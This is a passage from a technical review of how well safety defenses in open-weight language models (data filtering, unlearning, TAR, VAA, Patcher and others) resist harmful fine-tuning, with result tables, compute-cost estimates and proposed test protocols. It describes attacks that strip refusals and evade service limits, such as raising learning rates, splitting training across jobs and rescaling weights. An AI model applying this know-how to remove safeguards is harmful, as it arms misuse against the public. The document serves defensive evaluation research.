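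Casper and O'Brien also led the work on *Deep Ignorance*, which makes its 10,000 steps a developers' figure too.

### An outside test of the filtered models

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues attacked the released models. They changed the weights in ways that took little compute and left the models' outputs the same, as in the earlier example with two weights. This sped up learning in the strongly filtered model and slowed it in the unfiltered one. They then trained the models on 1,173 of the WMDP-Bio questions and held back the other 100. The table gives the percentage accuracy after 293 steps, averaged over three seeds.

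| Model | Training questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Without any changes to the weights, the filtered model learned less than the unfiltered one. Speeding up the filtered model's learning closed the gap on the training questions and more than halved it on the held-back ones. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it look more resistant than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

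The results don't fully support that conclusion. A high score on the training questions may only mean that the model memorized answers the attacker already had. The held-back questions are more relevant, but there are only 100 of them, so chance could move a score by about ten points, and the remaining six-point gap could be real or due to chance. The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues didn't try speeding up the unfiltered model, which might have widened the gap again.

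The test was about 34 times shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000-step attack and used benchmark questions instead of scientific papers, so it doesn't replicate that attack. But it shows that the filtered models' advantage depends partly on how the attacker prepares the weights, which the original tests didn't vary.

### Why these step counts don't apply to refusals

A model that refuses harmful requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them. The attacker only has to make it stop refusing, and the same small change works for many questions. That is why 100 malicious examples were enough in one of the first studies of harmful fine-tuning. If the harmful knowledge was filtered out of the model's training data, the attacker has to supply it. Training the model on one fact doesn't teach it an unrelated one, so the attack needs data that covers the whole subject.

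The steps also differ in size. In the 10,000-step attack, each step contained about 30,500 tokens of scientific text. If harmful answers average 200 tokens, each step in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues contained about 1,600 tokens. Surviving 10,000 steps of training on biology papers is therefore almost no evidence of whether a model would keep refusing after 10,000 steps of training on harmful answers.

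O'Brien and colleagues tested the distinction on two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters. Another group had trained one of them on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning on harmful answers, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the unfiltered one. It was much easier to manipulate with prompts containing examples of harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest filtering can keep out precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not a general willingness to help with harmful requests. The result fits the explanation, though the models were small.

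Filtering doesn't always keep knowledge out either. Casper and colleagues mention that one version was ineffective when OpenAI applied it to its open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that attackers may be able to recover filtered capabilities by fine-tuning models trained on biological data.

### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

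In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defense to data filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most heavily medical documents from the training data. Then, once every 50 training steps, they included a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text.

They attacked the models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until each model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached that level with the least data. The table gives the results for models with about one billion parameters.

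| Defense | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, plus unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

The attacks undid every defense, though suppression made the attack about 20 times as long as filtering alone did. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model (113 million parameters), so it may keep growing in larger ones. But an attack of 2.09 million tokens uses only about 0.01% as many tokens as the model saw in pretraining, and at 30,500 tokens per step it would take fewer than 70 steps.

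In this test, 0.10 million tokens were enough to undo document filtering, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* reportedly resisted 305 million. The two tests define a successful attack differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers, the measure used here, by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer the specialist questions in *Deep Ignorance*. The models also differ in size and in what the filters removed, but the comparison still shows how much a claim of durability depends on the definition of success.

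*DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* both find that it helps to start defending a model before it has learned the material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found the same. Its filtering was up to ten times as robust as an unlearning method applied after training. These results don't help a developer protect the refusals of a model that already has the knowledge.

### Is the defended Zephyr safe or just weak?

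The candidates for a defense that preserves refusals under a large budget are weaker. Patcher kept its lead as attacks grew longer, but those results come from its developers, and neither the 72 long runs nor TamperBench included it. The released version of TAR preserved some refusals, but the model had lost much of its general ability.

The best result from outside testers is VAA on Zephyr-7B-β. In the long runs by Zloczower and colleagues, its StrongREJECT score never exceeded 0.069 at any of the three learning rates. However, VAA had already done a lot of damage before the attack, when the model scored 0.425 on the test of general ability, against 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr. Guessing gives about 0.25, so VAA had removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing. After the attack at the highest learning rate, the general ability score fell to 0.378.

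A weak model could get a low harmfulness score because it can't write a useful answer, but weakness alone may not explain the result. Qwen3 with VAA still scored 0.241 for harmfulness after its general ability, measured by multiple-choice questions, had fallen to the level of guessing. A model can therefore do very badly on those questions and still produce answers that the judge considers harmful.

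Alternatively, VAA may have left Zephyr unable to learn much of anything. Fine-tuning the defended model on a harmless task with the same settings would test this. If it learned the task normally, there would be a much stronger case that VAA specifically blocks harmful training. If it didn't, VAA would have undermined fine-tuning in general, which is one of the main reasons to download the model.

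The result is also the best of 24 combinations of defense and model, and it comes from a single build of the defense. VAA didn't hold up nearly as well on Qwen3 or Llama-3.1. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the defended Zephyr would withstand a longer attack. Even if it did, few developers would want to release a model that had lost this much ability before anyone attacked it.

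## What budget would a credible claim of durability need?

Any test of a fixed length, including the VAA test on Zephyr, leaves open whether a longer attack would have worked. The rule of doubling an attack's length and checking that success has leveled off comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). That paper is about image classifiers, where an attacker searches for a small change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it.

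Tests of image attacks let the attacker change the picture only slightly, which is part of how the problem is defined. Limiting how long the attacker can search only weakens the test. A cap on fine-tuning steps also weakens the test, unless a fine-tuning service enforces that cap.

### Doubling the budget

An attacker can double the number of steps, the number of distinct harmful examples or the number of tries, so testers should double each one separately. Each longer attack needs its own learning-rate schedule.

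Booster fails this check, according to its own paper's results. When Huang and colleagues increased the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000 examples and kept the number of epochs the same, Booster's harmful score rose from 8.3 to 33.6.

A flat curve can have several explanations, and the undefended model helps to tell them apart:

| Defended model | Undefended model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat and low, ability intact | High | The defense held up to this budget |
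| Flat and high | High | The defense failed |
| Flat and low | Low | The attack was too weak to test anything |
| Low, with a large loss of ability | High | The attack ruined the defended model |

The check can still miss a failing defense. In the Panacea tests, the undefended model's harmful score rose sharply only late in the run, so doubling the length of a short attack might have left the score unchanged. Testers should also plot the model's error on harmful answers, which started to fall much earlier.

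A slow rise in the harmful score is also hard to detect. With 1,000 prompts, two scores near 50 can differ by about 4 points by chance. A defense that got 3 points worse with every doubling of the budget could therefore pass each check and still be 30 points worse after ten doublings, when the budget is about 1,000 times larger. Testers can guard against this by including at least one attack that is ten or a hundred times longer than the others.

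Carlini and colleagues also recommend an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, so if it doesn't, the testers have made a mistake. The useful result is how much the attacker had to change the image. The equivalent for fine-tuning is to train until the model exceeds a chosen harmfulness threshold and report the budget this took. A result such as "harmful after 40,000 presentations, against 4,000 without the defense" is more informative than two scores at a single budget.

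### What the attacks cost

For open weights, the doubling has to stop somewhere, and a sensible place is the point where attackers can't afford to continue. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The times below are rough estimates from this rule, not published measurements. They assume a model with 7 billion parameters, 200 tokens per example and a GPU that performs 4e14 operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. For an attack with 20,000 presentations:

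- 20,000 × 200 = 4 million tokens
- 6 × 7 billion × 4 million = 1.7e17 operations
- 1.7e17 / 4e14 = about 420 seconds, or 7 minutes

| Attack | Size | Estimated time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine or Booster default | 20,000 presentations | 7 minutes |
| Three-epoch run by Zloczower and colleagues | 27,000 presentations | 9 minutes |
| Lisa default | 100,000 presentations | 35 minutes |
| 40-trial TamperBench search, training only | About 213,000 presentations | 75 minutes |
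| Attack on 300 million tokens | 300 million tokens | Under 9 hours |

Two published timings can be compared with the table's estimates. Booster's default attack took about six minutes, close to the estimate. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on 305 million tokens took 34 GPU-hours, almost four times the estimate, so the table's estimates may be too low for the long attacks. But at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, 34 GPU-hours would still cost only about $100.

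The compute needed for training therefore can't by itself justify a low cap on an attacker's training steps when a model's weights are open. By the same estimate, the 500 steps that Tamirisa and colleagues gave as a reasonable limit take about a minute and a half with batches of 8, and 22 minutes with batches of 128.

Their underlying principle, to exclude only attackers with a significant fraction of the computing power used in pretraining, is better than their example. If "significant" means 1%, the largest attack budget to test for the models in *Deep Ignorance* would be about 156 GPU-hours, or six and a half days on one GPU. The 1% figure is arbitrary, but even 0.1% would allow far longer attacks than most defense papers test.

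### Minimum tests for a fine-tuning service

A provider should test the full range of settings that its customers can choose. Testers need to search within that range because the highest values aren't always the most damaging; a high learning rate can ruin the model. The weak attack in TamperBench is a good example of such a test. Booster's results there differed greatly between two models, so a provider has to repeat the search for every model it offers.

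Testers should run the attack data through the provider's data filter and train on whatever gets through. Suppose an attacker uploads 10,000 harmful examples and the provider removes only the flagged ones. At the 7.71% miss rate that Huang and colleagues measured, about 770 would remain, nearly eight times as many as in the default Vaccine and Booster attacks. A provider that rejects the whole upload is better protected.

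A limit on training steps per job may not limit an attacker's total steps. If customers can fine-tune a model that they have already fine-tuned, they can run ten jobs of 2,000 steps each, for a total of 20,000. The provider has to either limit the total across jobs or test the defense against that total.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack refutes a defense only if it stays within the limits the defense's developers stated.

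### Minimum tests for open weights

With open weights, the attacker chooses everything, so the list of tests is longer. Each test below would have exposed a problem that a published evaluation missed or that a later one found.

| Test | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Search over learning rates, from too low to learn to high enough to ruin the model | RepNoise, TAR and SAM-unlearning lasted more than 510 steps at 1e-6, but no more than about 126 at 5e-6 |
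| Train until harmfulness levels off, then double the budget | Harmfulness rose in all 72 defended runs by Zloczower and colleagues |
| Run LoRA and full-parameter attacks, each with its own learning-rate search | TAR partly withstood a full-parameter attack, but a LoRA attack largely defeated it |
| Use purely harmful data | With 5,000 harmful examples, Vaccine scored 53.4 and the undefended model 52.6 |
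| Repeat the attack with at least five random seeds | Qi and colleagues' worst run out of five overturned the main results for RepNoise and TAR |
| Set a capability limit | One full-parameter attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18% |
| Attack an undefended reference in the same way | At 1e-5, the attack in the RepNoise tests left even the undefended model safe |

Harmful data should come from more than one collection, because Patcher did much worse when the attack used harmful examples from a different source than the ones it was trained on. Five seeds are also a bare minimum, since five failed attacks could still be bad luck.

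The capability limit depends on which ability testers measure. Hossain and colleagues looked at 28 attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%. In 79% to 89% of them, scores on instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests also fell by at least 10%. Scores on a test of biology research skills didn't follow MMLU-Pro scores at all. One general test is a reasonable screen, but a developer worried about biology should test biology skills directly.

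The undefended reference has to be the same size as the defended model because small models can look safer than they are. After malicious attacks, the Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the one with 8 billion. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time), and the smaller model scored lower mostly because its answers were worse.

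Carlini and colleagues would also test against an attacker who knows how the defense works. They consider tests with standard attacks and default settings of very limited use, because researchers developed those attacks against older defenses. An attack may need little adaptation. Qi and colleagues' attack on TAR needed only a slower start to training.

Their advice on reporting also applies here. An attacker can keep several fine-tuned models and use whichever one answers a particular question. If two attacked models each answer 30% of the harmful prompts, together they answer between 30% and 60%, depending on the overlap. Testers should therefore count a prompt as answered if any of the attacked models answers it, and do the same for the undefended models.

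### How developers size their own attacks

A developer can attack its own model before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars for computing, who could do a lot of further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

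At $3 per GPU-hour, $1 million buys about 330,000 hours, roughly 10,000 times what O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took. The attack wouldn't be 10,000 times as long, because gpt-oss is a much larger model and Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which requires the model to generate many answers to learn from. The $1 million is also the budget of the attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind, and they may have spent a different amount. Outsiders can't check what they spent because they deliberately published only an outline of the training.

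They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With only mild tuning, it refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. In biology, it scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own tests, and about level with or slightly above the best open-weight models. The cybersecurity training made little difference.

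Wallace and colleagues assumed that a determined attacker could remove the model's refusals and tested what the model could do afterward, so their study did not test durability. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights, and that reasoning doesn't depend on the refusals surviving. A developer that can't show durability should also base its argument on what its model can do without refusals, because the evidence on defenses gives little reason to count on refusals after release.

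Even a million-dollar budget doesn't guarantee that a test will find the worst case. Wallace and colleagues trained on only 264 cybersecurity challenges, none of which involved previously unknown flaws in real software. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and incomplete, and that further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more. A budget stated only in dollars or GPU-hours leaves out the training data, which may have limited this test more than money or compute did.

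Other developers have since run similar tests. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case capabilities of Inkling, released in July 2026. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists fine-tuning among the purposes of the release, so modified versions were certain to appear. The evaluations included versions with refusals suppressed, according to NVIDIA's model page, *thinkingmachines inkling*. Thinking Machines Lab concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Again, this conclusion doesn't require the model's safeguards to last.

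In November 2026, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, called for developers to treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. It divides attackers into four groups:

- Ordinary users, who don't change the weights and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
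- Skilled developers, who have one multi-GPU machine and public fine-tuning tools.
- Professional teams, who can fine-tune all the weights.
- Well-resourced actors, whose computing power and expertise are comparable to a developer's.

These groups can help one another, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Tse and colleagues conclude that the interaction between the groups matters more than any one of them. A test should therefore use the budget of the strongest attacker who is likely to attempt the attack and might share the result. Even the second group has a large compute budget. One machine with eight GPUs provides 1,344 GPU-hours in a week, about 40 times as many as the attack that trained on 305 million tokens used.

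The framework also covers changes other than fine-tuning, such as merging two models or editing weights directly. Passing every test in the table above is not evidence that a defense resists these changes, and its developers should say so.

### Can academic groups afford these tests?

The 72 defended runs were part of a larger experiment with 96 attacks and 324,000 training steps. By the same rule of thumb, the training took about 15 GPU-hours, or perhaps 60 at the slower speed that O'Brien and colleagues' timing implies. Zloczower and colleagues also saved 2,016 checkpoints and had each one answer 1,000 harmful prompts, producing about two million answers of up to 512 tokens. Generating and judging those answers may well have taken more GPU time than the attacks, and building the defended models took additional time.

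A smaller plan could still cover most of the list for a model with 7 billion parameters:

- **Search:** 5 learning rates × 2 kinds of attack × 2 datasets × 2 models (defended and undefended) = 40 runs of 20,000 presentations, or 4.7 hours.
- **Doubling:** the two most damaging settings, doubled four times on both models, or 14 hours.
- **Repeats:** five more seeds of the longest attack on the defended model, or 9.3 hours.

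The total is 28 GPU-hours, or about 110 at the slower speed. At $3 an hour, that would cost between $80 and $340. Testers can save on evaluation by using fewer prompts during the search and the full set only for the most damaging attacks. Full-parameter training needs more memory than one GPU usually has, so a group may have to rent several at once.

Larger models cost more to test, which limits what researchers test. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials instead of 40 on their two largest models and used only 64 harmful examples. They also skipped the search for one attack because each run took seven to eight times as long as a fine-tuning attack. The plan above would cost ten times as much for a 70-billion-parameter model, so an academic group could reasonably test less and claim less.

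Developers of defenses can reduce the work of outside testing by releasing their defended models. Carlini and colleagues describe an evaluation of image-classifier defenses in which the testers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. Zloczower and colleagues released neither their attacked models nor their defended ones. Withholding the attacked models makes sense for safety, but the results are harder to check without the defended ones.

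### No finite test proves durability

All of these tests could miss an attack that works. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a negative goal, because a defender has to show that no attack succeeds. They warn that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and some useless defenses would pass every item on it.

This is a good reason not to call a defense durable without stating a budget, but the tests are still useful. If a defense survives a serious search for attacks, an attacker probably has to find something new or use a larger budget than the testers did. If it has survived only one short attack at a low learning rate, raising the rate may be enough to break it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which of these is true.

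### What is delay worth?

A defense that only slows an attack can still be useful if its developers state how much it adds to the attack's cost. The attack of 20,000 presentations costs about 35 cents at $3 per GPU-hour. A defense that makes it ten times longer adds about $3, and one that makes it 1,000 times longer adds about $350. To add $1 million, a defense would have to make it nearly 3 million times longer. In the tests by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, TAR slowed the attack by a factor of three to seven for most of the learning rates.

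Slowing an attack by a given factor matters more when the attack is already demanding. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models already takes substantial computing power and expertise, so a tenfold delay there could put the attack out of reach for some groups. But the delay protects the public only until somebody finishes the attack and shares the model. Developers should therefore compare the added training with the training budget of the strongest likely attacker, who has to complete the attack only once.

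Delaying an attack is most valuable when the fine-tuning service caps the number of training steps. Suppose the undefended model becomes harmful after 1,500 steps and the provider stops every customer at 2,000. A defense that doubles the required number to 3,000 would stop the attack, as long as the attacker can't make up the difference with a higher learning rate, more harmful data or a second job.

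### How to word a bounded claim

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* concludes that Patcher is "a robust and efficient defense method" against full-parameter attacks. A reader can't tell from this how much training it withstands. The paper's own results would support a more precise statement:

> We fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps in batches of four, on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. At a learning rate of 1e-5, the attack succeeded on 20.9% of harmful prompts with Patcher and 51.1% without it. At 5e-5, it succeeded on 64.4% with Patcher and 79.9% without it.

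This version of the claim is less impressive, but a provider could use it to decide whether Patcher suits a service with a low cap on the learning rate. Other researchers could also refute it if it were false. Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim with no stated limits on the attacker is either impossible or trivial to refute.

A claim about open weights should also say how hard the testers searched and what they left out. With invented numbers, it might read:

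> We ran 150 LoRA and full-parameter attacks of up to 320,000 presentations, with learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-3 and purely harmful data. No attacked model that kept at least 90% of the original model's ability had a StrongREJECT score above 0.15. The undefended model reached 0.80 within 8,000 presentations. We did not test model merging or direct edits to the weights.

Some defense papers already limit their claims. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes a partly protected release, in which users can train most of the weights but the provider locks a small part that matters for safety. The paper tests only attackers with materially fewer resources than the model's original training took, and it excludes attacks that remove or replace the locked part. Stating these exclusions is good practice, but "materially fewer" is too vague to serve as a budget by itself. It would also cover the attack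 that used 305 million training tokens, about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining.

Even a carefully worded claim needs updating when someone finds a better attack within its limits. Carlini and colleagues say that if a defense's developers report 99% accuracy under attack and later testers reduce it to 80%, everyone should cite 80% from then on. By that rule, papers that compare a new defense with RepNoise or TAR should use the scores that Qi and colleagues found, or run attacks at least as strong as theirs.
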